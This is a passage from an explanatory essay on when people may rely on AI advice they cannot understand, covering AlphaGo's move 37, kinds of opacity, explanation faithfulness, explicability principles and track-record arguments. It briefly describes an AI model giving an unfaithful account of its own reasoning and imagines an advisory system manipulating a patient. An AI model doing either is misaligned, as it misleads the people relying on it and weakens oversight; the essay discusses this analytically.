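# Accepting and overseeing AI advice that is right but cannot be explained to people

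## What it means for advice to be right but unexplained

An AI adviser is a system that makes recommendations a person may accept or reject, such as a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm or a risk score for a loan officer. In some fields these systems now do better than the people they advise, and they may do so through reasoning that those people cannot follow. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about when it is reasonable to act on such advice and how anyone could supervise the system that gives it. Part of the problem is old, since patients have always taken medicines on the word of doctors whose reasoning they could not follow, but with AI nobody may be able to follow the reasoning.

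The usual example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. AlphaGo's move 37 looked wrong. It resembled a familiar shape called a shoulder hit, but was further from the edge of the board than usual. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commentating live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. A viewer in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks Redmond assumed that whoever entered the move had misclicked. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to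 one.

Move 37 may have contributed less to AlphaGo's win than the legend suggests. Demis Hassabis, one of AlphaGo's creators, calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, disagrees in the LessWrong discussion, saying that by modern programs' evaluations the balance of the game hardly changed around move 37, Lee's answer was fine, and other moves were about as good. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones and then played the same move. The developer's account is better supported because anyone can download KataGo and repeat the analysis. Even if move 37 didn't decide the game, it was a good move that experts took for a blunder, so it is still an example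 of sound advice without visible grounds.

The developer doubts that anyone could have explained the move to them. A recent KataGo network gives it a weight of about 25 per cent before searching any variations, so there is no long calculation behind the choice for anyone to read. The move rests on an overall sense of which positions are better to have over the next 50 to 100 moves. The developer suspects that any explanation in words would satisfy curiosity without being a real explanation.

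### Where opacity comes from

A decision is opaque when the people relying on it cannot follow the reasons for it, even if the result is right. The same decision can therefore be opaque to one person and plain to another. The philosopher Paul Humphreys includes the person in his definition, which Müller (2025) quotes in *Deep opacity and AI*: a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Taken literally, this definition makes almost everything opaque to almost everyone. In a later version by Durán and Formanek, which Müller finds more useful, opacity depends only on whether the person can access and survey the steps of the justification.

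People fail to understand a system's grounds for different reasons. A bank may be able to find out exactly why its software refused a customer a credit card, yet tell the customer only that "the system has decided". Müller calls this shallow opacity and treats it as an exercise of power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes how developers use trade-secret and intellectual-property law to withhold data, prompts and the internal workings of their models. Other users have all the information but lack the training to understand it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, takes both of these reasons from a classification by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. Her third type, cognitive mismatch, matters most here. In a mismatch, people cannot understand any account of how the system reached its result, because the system has optimised over a very large number of variables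 at once, while people reason with a few meaningful concepts at a time.

A court order can end concealment, and study or help from an expert can make up for missing training. A mismatch between how a system computes and how people reason would remain even if everything were disclosed to a fully trained reader. DeepMind's engineers had access to every number in AlphaGo's network, and Redmond had a lifetime of experience with Go, but neither the numbers nor his experience provided the reason for Move 37 in a form that a person could use.

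A mismatch between human concepts and a machine's may not be permanent. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that systems based on neural networks are opaque "in practice and in principle", and Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for opacity that no expert could overcome with any amount of effort. The history of Go since 2016 only partly supports the claim that these systems are opaque in principle. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that by April 2017 players of all levels were trying out new moves and often rethinking centuries of inherited knowledge. Chess grandmasters have apparently picked up some strategies from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, so human concepts can move closer to a machine's. But KataGo's developer thinks that a professional who likes move 37 today does so mainly because practice with Go programs has reshaped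 their intuition, and that they could not give much of a reason for liking it. If so, people can learn a skill from a machine and still be unable to explain it.

### How the system got there, and why the answer is right

An "explanation" can mean an account of how a system reached its answer or an account of why the answer is right. The two are easy to confuse, and a simple arithmetic example shows the difference.

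In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the computation inside their language model Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found that it used two paths in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit, and combined them to get 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the method children learn at school: add the units, carry the 1, add the tens. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it isn't how Claude arrived at it. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain sums from text people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

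A true account of how a system reached its answer can also fail to justify that answer, even when the answer is right. In a case from 2017, an image classifier had learned to recognise pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of them. Pointing to the tag would accurately explain the classifier's answer but give no reason to believe that the picture shows a horse.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. These definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which warns that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on how a system decided. An explanation can have either property without being a good argument. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes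 the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu as saying that a faithful explanation need not contain any sound argument for the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as another word for persuasiveness and notes that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is plausible and sound but unfaithful. An accurate report of the copyright tag would be faithful but worthless as an argument.

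Müller argues that someone who asks "why?" after being refused credit wants a justification, and that a list of causes would not satisfy them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about "why did you say that?", which people answer by talking about the subject, never by reporting the activity of their neurons. People are also not especially reliable when they do describe their own thinking. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their decisions.

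To accept a single answer, a person needs only an argument they can check, even if the system didn't use that argument to reach the answer. But to predict what the system will do next time, they need a faithful explanation of how it works. Someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would expect it to make the mistakes schoolchildren make, and would probably look for its errors in the wrong place.

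### Taking someone's word for it

A person can accept an answer that comes without an argument, or with one they cannot assess. Deference means adopting an adviser's answer because of its source, not because one has judged the reasons for it. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that deference is so common that it mostly goes unnoticed. For example, people plan holidays around weather forecasts and leave their homes ahead of hurricanes without understanding the meteorology. Ross considers this reasonable and ethically responsible, and takes it as a model for using opaque AI.

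The comparison with the meteorologist is imperfect. The holidaymaker can't follow the meteorologist's reasoning for lack of training, but a second meteorologist can check it and object. When the obstacle is cognitive mismatch, there may be no human expert who can do that. For example, only another Go program could judge AlphaGo's move with any authority.

Unlike AlphaGo, advisers that use language can argue for their advice. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, and it includes honest argument. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A medical adviser that sets out the survival figures for two treatments is persuading the patient. If it invents a deadline, or brings up the patient's children at a frightened moment to keep the patient from reading the figures, it is manipulating them. Persuasion and manipulation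 are easy to distinguish in clear cases like these but harder when the advice is opaque, because a person who cannot follow the real reasons for it has trouble telling a fair simplification from an account chosen only because it persuades.

### What anyone can find out afterwards

Advice also differs in how soon and how clearly its results show whether it was good. A chess move or a weather forecast gets quick and clear feedback. A few hundred forecasts of a 30 per cent chance of rain will show whether rain followed about three times in ten, though one wet afternoon does not refute a single forecast. These results give an adviser a track record, the measured rate at which it has been right on past cases of a given kind. Even here, the feedback tends to be evidence about the adviser and only weak evidence about any one piece of advice. AlphaGo's victory was strong evidence that it played well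 but weak evidence about move 37, which was one of 211 moves in that game.

Feedback on a medical treatment is slow and partial. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Doctors address this with trials that compare groups of patients, but trials take years and cover only the treatments that someone thought worth testing. Public policy is harder to evaluate, because when a country reforms its schools, nobody can see what would have happened without the reform, and many other things change as well.

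Some advice gets no usable feedback. If an adviser recommends that a hospital give scarce organs to younger patients first, no later event will show that this was the morally right rule. The hospital can count the years of life it gained, but that won't settle whether years of life are the right thing to count. Feedback on long-range strategic advice comes too late to use, because the people who had to decide on a fifty-year plan will be gone before its outcome is known. In both cases there is no track record to consult, and a record from another area is not a reliable substitute. A system that forecasts well will not necessarily give good strategic advice, though people may be tempted to trust it on strategy for that reason.

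### Five views and five questions of fact

Five views compete over when people may accept advice that they cannot follow.

1. Advice must come with reasons, so that nobody has to act on a recommendation without being able to see what speaks for it.
2. A proven record is enough: if an adviser has been right often enough on cases of the same kind, people may rely on it whether or not anyone understands it.
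3. People should check the answer and leave the reasoning alone, since an answer is often much easier to test than to find.
4. Opposing advisers should argue before a judge (the person or weaker model that decides whether to accept an answer), because each has the ability and the incentive to expose the other's mistakes.
5. The most persuasive advisers deserve the least trust, because a system that can talk people into the truth can talk them into falsehoods as well.

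A person can hold more than one of these views. They might accept a weather forecast because of its track record but insist on reasons at a parole hearing. Which view is usable often depends on the kind of feedback available. Much of the disagreement between people who hold different views is about facts, which they can test with experiments.

People who demand reasons for advice assume that explanations help them tell good advice from bad. If so, explanations lead to appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But explanations could instead make all advice more convincing and so increase overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice. An explanation also may not give the system's real reasons. Claude's account of how it did addition did not, and it matters how common such cases are and whether anyone can detect them.

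If people can learn what the system knows, cognitive mismatch is temporary in a field, and the choice between deferring and understanding is less stark. If they cannot, it matters much more whether persuasive advisers tend to be right. Researchers say there is a truth advantage when an adviser convinces people more often by arguing for something true than for something false. A large truth advantage would favour having opposing advisers argue before a judge, while a small one would support distrust of persuasive systems.

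The remaining question is whether a person can oversee advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. Lawmakers have partly assumed an answer. European data-protection law, for instance, includes a right to an explanation, though lawyers dispute its extent. Researchers in scalable oversight, who look for ways that weaker judges can supervise more capable systems, treat the question as an open problem.

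## The view that advice must come with reasons

The demand for reasons has the most official support of the five views. In *AI4People*, Floridi and colleagues (2018) proposed five ethical principles for AI. Four (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly) come from medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, is that people should be able to understand how a system works and that somebody should be answerable for the way it works. Most other guidelines include a similar principle. According to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84 guidelines, more than any other principle.

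People who agree that advice must come with reasons defend that view on different grounds, which call for different kinds of explanation. An engineer hunting for a fault needs a faithful account of what the system did. A prisoner denied parole may care more about which rule the parole board applied and whether it is fair.

### Finding the fault behind a good score

An adviser can score well for a bad reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three institutions. Their network was picking up on the word "portable", which appears on some images and describes the X-ray machine rather than the lungs. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word helps predict who is sick,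 but it stops working wherever staff label or use their machines differently. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes research in which systems for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness, looking accurate and then failing in new hospitals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* suggests that this may happen because a hospital keeps one machine for its COVID-19 ward and the model learns to recognise that machine.

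Any doctor who saw these grounds would reject them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin retells the "portable" case and says the problem would never have gone unnoticed if people had been able to read the model. But Zech's team did notice it, in a network that nobody could read. Testing a model on patients from other hospitals can also reveal that something is wrong, even if it doesn't reveal the cause.

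*Three observations about justifying AI* (Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2022) describes a model that rated people with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that acted on the prediction and treated them less aggressively would have removed the cause of their lower death rate. Testing the model in a second hospital would probably not have exposed the problem, because doctors there would also have treated asthmatic patients aggressively and the prediction would have been correct again. A doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" would have been suspicious immediately. Reasons are most useful for finding errors when the records themselves are misleading, provided that the reader knows enough to recognise a bad reason. How often explanations help people do this has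 to be tested by experiment.

Some people would object to the scanner clue even if it were perfectly reliable. The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* compares the clue to a puzzle from the philosophy of law. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet many philosophers think a court should not convict any of them on that evidence alone. The comparison doesn't work well for diagnosis, because a doctor who learned that 99 per cent of the patients from one machine had tuberculosis ought to test the next patient straight away. It works better for punishments and refusals, where a high probability doesn't seem to be enough.

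### Grounds that people can contest

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a computer model to help identify bad teachers, and it dismissed some teachers partly because of the results. The model was complex and its developer kept it secret, so the teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

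The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions owe people explanations. Her argument rests on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to put their interests to those who make decisions about them, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. This interest is weighty when an institution has power over people who cannot avoid dealing with it. People often have some evidence that something has gone wrong, but too little to act on. Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests as part of his applications. A friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible grounds for a discrimination complaint, but most applicants with the same information would not have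 known what to do with it.

Vredenburgh asks institutions to state their rules in general terms and the reasons for having them, but not to disclose every detail of how they decide. She also wants them to provide experts who can help people use this information free of charge. In Australia, an automated system for recovering overpaid benefits assumed that people earned their yearly income in equal amounts each fortnight, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without knowing how the system had processed their own file. For some procedures, even a general description may be too inaccurate to use. Vredenburgh would rule out such procedures if the stakes are high, the decision imposes harms or distributes entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to comply. She is more lenient about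 benefits such as jobs, where it matters mainly that all applicants are equally well placed.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. He is concerned with the power that officials and large companies exercise when they use AI to govern people. Even if they decide well, they must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, and citizens must be able to find out whether they do. Lazar imagines a town that chooses 100 litter wardens at random and in secret, and keeps no record. A passer-by whom a warden orders to pick up litter can't tell the warden from a bully, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its wardens any authority. Explanations of AI decisions should therefore let a reasonably competent citizen see, among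 other things, what rules and data the system used, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who authorised it. He thinks this is possible without a detailed technical account of the model.

One objection is that most patients would rather have a treatment that works for unknown reasons than an inferior one that doctors understand. Lazar accepts this but says that medicine is unusual because researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. These conditions often don't hold when AI is used to govern. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can check whether that defendant would have been arrested again if released.

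Both arguments concern what institutions do to people, so they apply to AI advice when an official acts on it. They give a parole board a strong reason to refuse opaque advice, but they barely apply to someone who asks an AI system how to invest their own savings.

### Answering for a decision

Medicine may be an exception to Lazar's argument, but the doctor's responsibility provides a separate argument for requiring reasons there. Suppose a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, the doctor passes this on, and the patient asks why. If the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient counted, the doctor can't say whether the system gave more weight to a longer life or a more comfortable one, so the patient can't judge whether the recommendation suits them. The patient can still consent, but the choice isn't well informed. They may also be less willing to tolerate bad side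 effects from a treatment that nobody can justify to them.

Being responsible for a decision includes being able to answer questions about it. If a doctor can explain a decision only by saying that the system recommended it, the doctor is no longer responsible for it, and perhaps no one is. Rudin points out that companies can profit from a predictive model without being responsible for the quality of its individual predictions. A prisoner might serve extra years because of a typing error in a risk assessment, and the company that sold the software would lose nothing.

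This argument allows some uses of opaque systems. A doctor can use one like a spellchecker, to suggest a diagnosis they missed, and then confirm it from their own knowledge. A patient for whom everything else has failed may also reasonably accept advice that nobody can explain. Outside these cases, a doctor who disagrees with the system and cannot confirm its answer would stick to their own judgement or tell the patient about the disagreement.

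Critics reply that doctors already prescribe things they don't understand. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports the philosopher Alex John London's example of lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works. But a doctor who prescribes lithium can still give reasons. They can look up who took part in the trials and how many improved, and explain how this patient resembles the participants. When an AI's recommendation is opaque, the doctor may not know which resemblances matter.

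This answer only partly succeeds, because the doctor's reasons for prescribing lithium are themselves a track record. If researchers tested an AI adviser on similar patients, the doctor could cite those results in the same way. The argument from responsibility is stronger when a system recommends something that no trial has covered, as it might after combining evidence from thousands of studies of other conditions.

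### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should build models that people can understand from the start. Many instead try to make an opaque model acceptable by adding a second, simpler model that imitates it and serves as its explanation.

She first argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth adding must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the original model. Her argument goes too far. An explanation of a single decision can be true while leaving out every part of the model that didn't affect that decision. People might also trust the original model because of its results, whatever they think of the explanation.

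Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of relying on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have relied only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. ProPublica's model would have produced similar scores in either case, so it couldn't show whether COMPAS relied on race.

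Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

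where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. The length of the COMPAS form is a risk in itself. If clerks get 1 per cent of the entries wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73 per cent.

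Rudin therefore suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would make companies that introduce opaque models report how well readable ones perform. She argues that choosing a readable model usually doesn't mean losing accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved their predictions by much more. Hatherley and colleagues add that a less accurate model may be better for patients if doctors understand it, because doctors may ignore or misuse one they don't.

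Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of arrests. She argues that engineers can build some readability into image recognition too, but says readability is much harder to define there. Where a readable model is just as good, there is little reason to use the opaque one, and courts should not have needed COMPAS. But her proposed law would not have applied to AlphaGo, since nobody had a readable program that played Go as well. Nor would it apply to any other adviser that is valuable because it does what no short list of rules can do.

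### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the principle of explicability is misdirected because the need for reasons depends on the particular decision and the harm it could do, not on the kind of system that makes it. Someone who is refused a loan should get reasons whether a clerk or a neural network refused it, but nobody needs reasons from software that sorts holiday photographs. Requiring every AI system to be explicable would deprive people of useful systems in cases where an explanation has no value.

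This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but those who think advice must come with reasons can accept it, and Vredenburgh's and Rudin's proposals already depend on the stakes. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025), Cheon still attaches the duty to algorithms, but only as a prima facie duty, which weightier considerations can override. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they agree that explanations are sometimes important.

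Robbins makes a more ambitious argument, the "catch" in his title. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that anyone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. The X-ray case suggests that using an explanation takes less knowledge than he assumes. A radiologist knows that the type of scanner is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, but could not write down everything that makes a shadow on a lung look like pneumonia. People can therefore use explanations to spot bad reasons even if they could not list all the good ones.

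### Good reasons without a view of the workings

Muralidharan and colleagues make a rival proposal, in which doctors must be able to give good reasons for their decisions but what happened inside the system doesn't matter. An opaque model would make the recommendation, and a second model would write a medical justification for the doctor to assess. If the justification is nonsense, as it would be in the asthma case, that suggests the first model has gone wrong. Existing software can already write justifications for identifying birds in pictures. For example, it will justify calling a bird a western grebe by pointing out its long white neck and red eyes, which distinguish it from similar species.

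Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, mention the common criticism that explanations engineers add afterwards merely rationalise what the model did. On this proposal, a rationalisation is fine if its reasons are good. It also gives people the justification Müller thinks they want when they ask "why?"

Justifying advice this way leaves some faults hidden. Suppose that the first model diagnoses pneumonia because it has read the word "portable", and the second points to a shadow on the lung. If the shadow is really there, the patient has received good advice and a good argument for it, but nobody has learned that the first model will fail in another hospital. Similarly, a lender could give a sensible reason for every refusal while holding one group of applicants to a stricter standard, and people would discover this only by comparing many cases. Lazar rejects mere justification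 for a related reason. It shows that a decision was good, but not how the powerful reached it or whether they had the authority to make it.

The proposal also has trouble when people cannot understand the good reasons. Muralidharan and colleagues admit that current medical knowledge will sometimes offer no plausible justification for the best treatment, and that doctors who always overrule the system in such cases will tend to make worse decisions. They still see some value in insisting on reasons, because doctors who understand a condition can cope when circumstances change, whereas a system that has proved reliable in one setting may not be in another, and because doctors who only follow recommendations stop learning. They also consider letting the patient choose between the treatment the doctor can justify and the one the system recommends. But unconscious patients cannot choose, patients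 cannot decide which of them a hospital should treat first, and many would struggle to compare a doctor's reasons with a machine's record.

If AlphaGo had come with a second model to justify move 37, that model could have given Michael Redmond an argument he was unable to assess, or an appealing rationalisation based on the shape of the stones. Training that rewarded justifications experts accept would tend to favour the rationalisation. Muralidharan and colleagues assume that any competent professional can tell a genuine medical justification from a spurious one. That is plausible for asthma, but people lack this ability when the reasoning is beyond them. The proposal is useful when people could not have found the answer themselves but can follow a good argument for it. When they can't follow the argument either, insisting on a justification means turning down good advice or accepting a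 rationalisation.

### The hidden reasons of human experts

Nisbett and Wilson's findings suggest that human experts rationalise too. John Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, therefore ask whether demanding true reasons from an AI system is a double standard. Similarly, Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that it can be rational to trust the classifications scientists make by eye, even though nobody can guarantee that irrelevant features didn't unconsciously influence the scientists.

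The objection does little to weaken the arguments about contesting decisions. Vredenburgh applies the same requirement to human bureaucracies, and one of her main examples is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which never tells the defendant what he is accused of. Lazar replies that the explanations he wants don't depend on anyone's insight into their own mind. Even a judge who is wrong about their own motives can state the evidence, the rule and the procedure, and others can check whether similar cases ended the same way.

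The comparison with human experts is more of a problem for those who want faithful reasons so that they can find errors, because human experts often cannot give such reasons. There are still grounds for examining machines more closely than people. A radiologist's blind spot affects that radiologist's patients, and colleagues may not share it, but a flaw in a widely used model recurs wherever the model is used. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, such as through tiredness or prejudice, whereas few would have guessed that a machine might diagnose pneumonia from the word "portable". Hatherley and colleagues conclude that the comparison with human minds is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, but that it doesn't rule out preferring readable ones.

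Anyone who insists on reasons still has to explain why patients and courts should rely on experts whose real grounds they cannot see. If the stated grounds are often invented, something else must justify much of that reliance. Training and professional licences may be part of the justification, and so may the expert's past results, which an AI adviser can also have.

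## The view that a proven record is enough

On this view, people should judge an adviser by its results. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), the medical professor Nigam Shah says that doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. They do so because randomised trials have shown that the drugs help. Shah thinks that "judicious testing should be enough" for medical AI too. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, since it applies to AI models the standards of evidence that medicine already uses for other treatments.

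### Trusting results over theories

The philosophers Alex John London, Maya Krishnan and Juan Durán defend the view that a system needs no explanation if it is reliable enough, even when the stakes are high. Buijsman (2026) discusses all three in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

London, who gave the example of lithium, points out that medical explanations have a poor record. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Surgeons could explain this theory to patients, but clinical trials showed that it was false.

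London also responds to the case of the model that rated people with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia. The model correctly predicted who would die under existing treatment. It would have gone wrong only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed treatment, which nobody had tested it for. London would therefore have regulators approve AI systems for specific uses, as they do with drugs, after tests on patients from several places and trials against current practice. His rule would have prevented the mistake, provided that somebody noticed that predicting deaths under existing treatment is different from deciding who needs treatment.

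Doctors sometimes reject good advice because of the model's reasons for it. Shah describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital that relied partly on whether a priest had visited the patient. A doctor looking for a medical cause might dismiss the prediction, although it was accurate and would have given the hospital time to call the family. Shah says that for that purpose, the doctor needs to know only that the model was right in nine of the last ten such cases.

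Krishnan argues that people usually want explanations as a means to something else, which they can often get more directly. If they want justification for believing an answer, the system's reliability can provide it. If they are worried about discrimination, they can compare the system's results for different groups. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* supports her on the second point, noting that researchers have found biases in a system that nobody could explain.

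### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the view into a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's answer if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy answers most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Under this theory, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if they don't know how it calculated the dose.

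They also argue that explanations can't do this by themselves. If engineers add a second program to explain dose-AI, the staff need grounds for trusting that program too, because its workings are also opaque. This is a good argument against relying on explanations that imitate an opaque model, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, which anyone can read in full.

Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. Engineers can compare its answers with known solutions and with experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model. They can look at how similar methods have succeeded or failed. Experts in the subject can also judge the system and its answers.

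A good test score is therefore only part of the evidence. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, illustrates this with a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network sorted about 95 per cent of them correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its answers justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features.

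This stricter idea of reliability is more plausible, but closer to the view that advice must come with reasons. People can reject the network despite its score only if they know that it uses faces, and that a face is a bad reason to call someone a criminal. Someone who looked only at the score would have accepted the network, at least until it failed on new photographs.

### Laypeople and experts

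Ross's comparison between opaque AI and human experts also supports relying on a record. It draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that people can have good reasons to believe an expert even if they haven't studied the evidence, couldn't study it, and wouldn't understand it. In his view, they need only good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for the belief.

Patients rely on medical schools and licensing bodies, which examine doctors and can stop bad ones from practising, and seldom look up a doctor's results themselves. Ross hopes that similar institutions will certify AI systems, and would also check whether systems with different designs and training data agree. But people took a long time to learn which human qualifications to trust, and opaque AI has a short and uneven history. Ross suggests that counting epochs, the number of times a model has gone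 through its training data, might substitute for a longer history. That seems more like counting a student's hours of revision than a doctor's years in practice, because during training the model sees the same material each time and nobody depends on its answers.

Ross doesn't think a good record always justifies using an opaque system. If the stakes are high and a readable process would work equally well, people should use the readable one. Otherwise, the benefits of using the opaque system must exceed both the harm from its possible failures and the harm from not doing the task.

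### When adviser and user disagree

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that when an AI adviser has a better record than its user, the adviser's answer should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. He calls this view AI preemptionism. It adapts an argument that the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski have made about human authorities. They argue that if someone is reliably better than you at answering a kind of question, any compromise between their judgement and yours will tend to be less accurate than theirs alone.

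Some arithmetic shows how strong the argument is. Suppose that an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and a user 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent, so the adviser does equally well on the questions the user gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.285 + 0.035 = 0.32

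They therefore disagree on 32 per cent of questions, and the adviser is right in 0.285 / 0.32, or 89 per cent, of those disagreements. A user who always follows the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, while one who sticks to their own answer in a random half of the disagreements is right only 82.5 per cent of the time. Always following the adviser means giving up a correct answer in about one disagreement in nine, but the user can't tell which disagreements those are.

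Agreement between the adviser and the user is weaker confirmation if they make the same mistakes. When their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98 per cent of the time. But suppose the user also gets wrong every question the adviser gets wrong, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty records. Out of 100 questions, they now agree on 75 and get five of those wrong. Their shared answers are right 93 per cent of the time, which is lower than the adviser's overall record, and the user catches none of the adviser's errors. Ross's proposal to look for agreement between AI systems has the same weakness if the systems learned from similar data.

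An average can also hide cases in which the adviser is weak. If one case in ten is unusual, an adviser that is right on 98 per cent of ordinary cases and 68 per cent of unusual ones still has a record of 95 per cent. A user who is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds should trust themselves slightly more than the adviser on the unusual ones. If a kind of case never came up in testing, people can't tell from the record how well the adviser will do on it.

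The user may also know something that the adviser doesn't. In the original example, the odds in a disagreement are about eight to one in the adviser's favour. To overrule it, the user needs evidence that is more than eight times as likely to turn up when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. A doctor has such evidence if she knows that the patient is allergic to the recommended drug and the allergy isn't in the file. A vague feeling that the recommendation is odd is probably not enough.

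People seem to overrule advisers much more often than they have such evidence. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time with the system's help and 55.5 per cent without it. An adviser's record improves decisions only if people believe it, and they seem to learn how accurate an adviser is only when they get feedback.

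### Keeping one's own reasons

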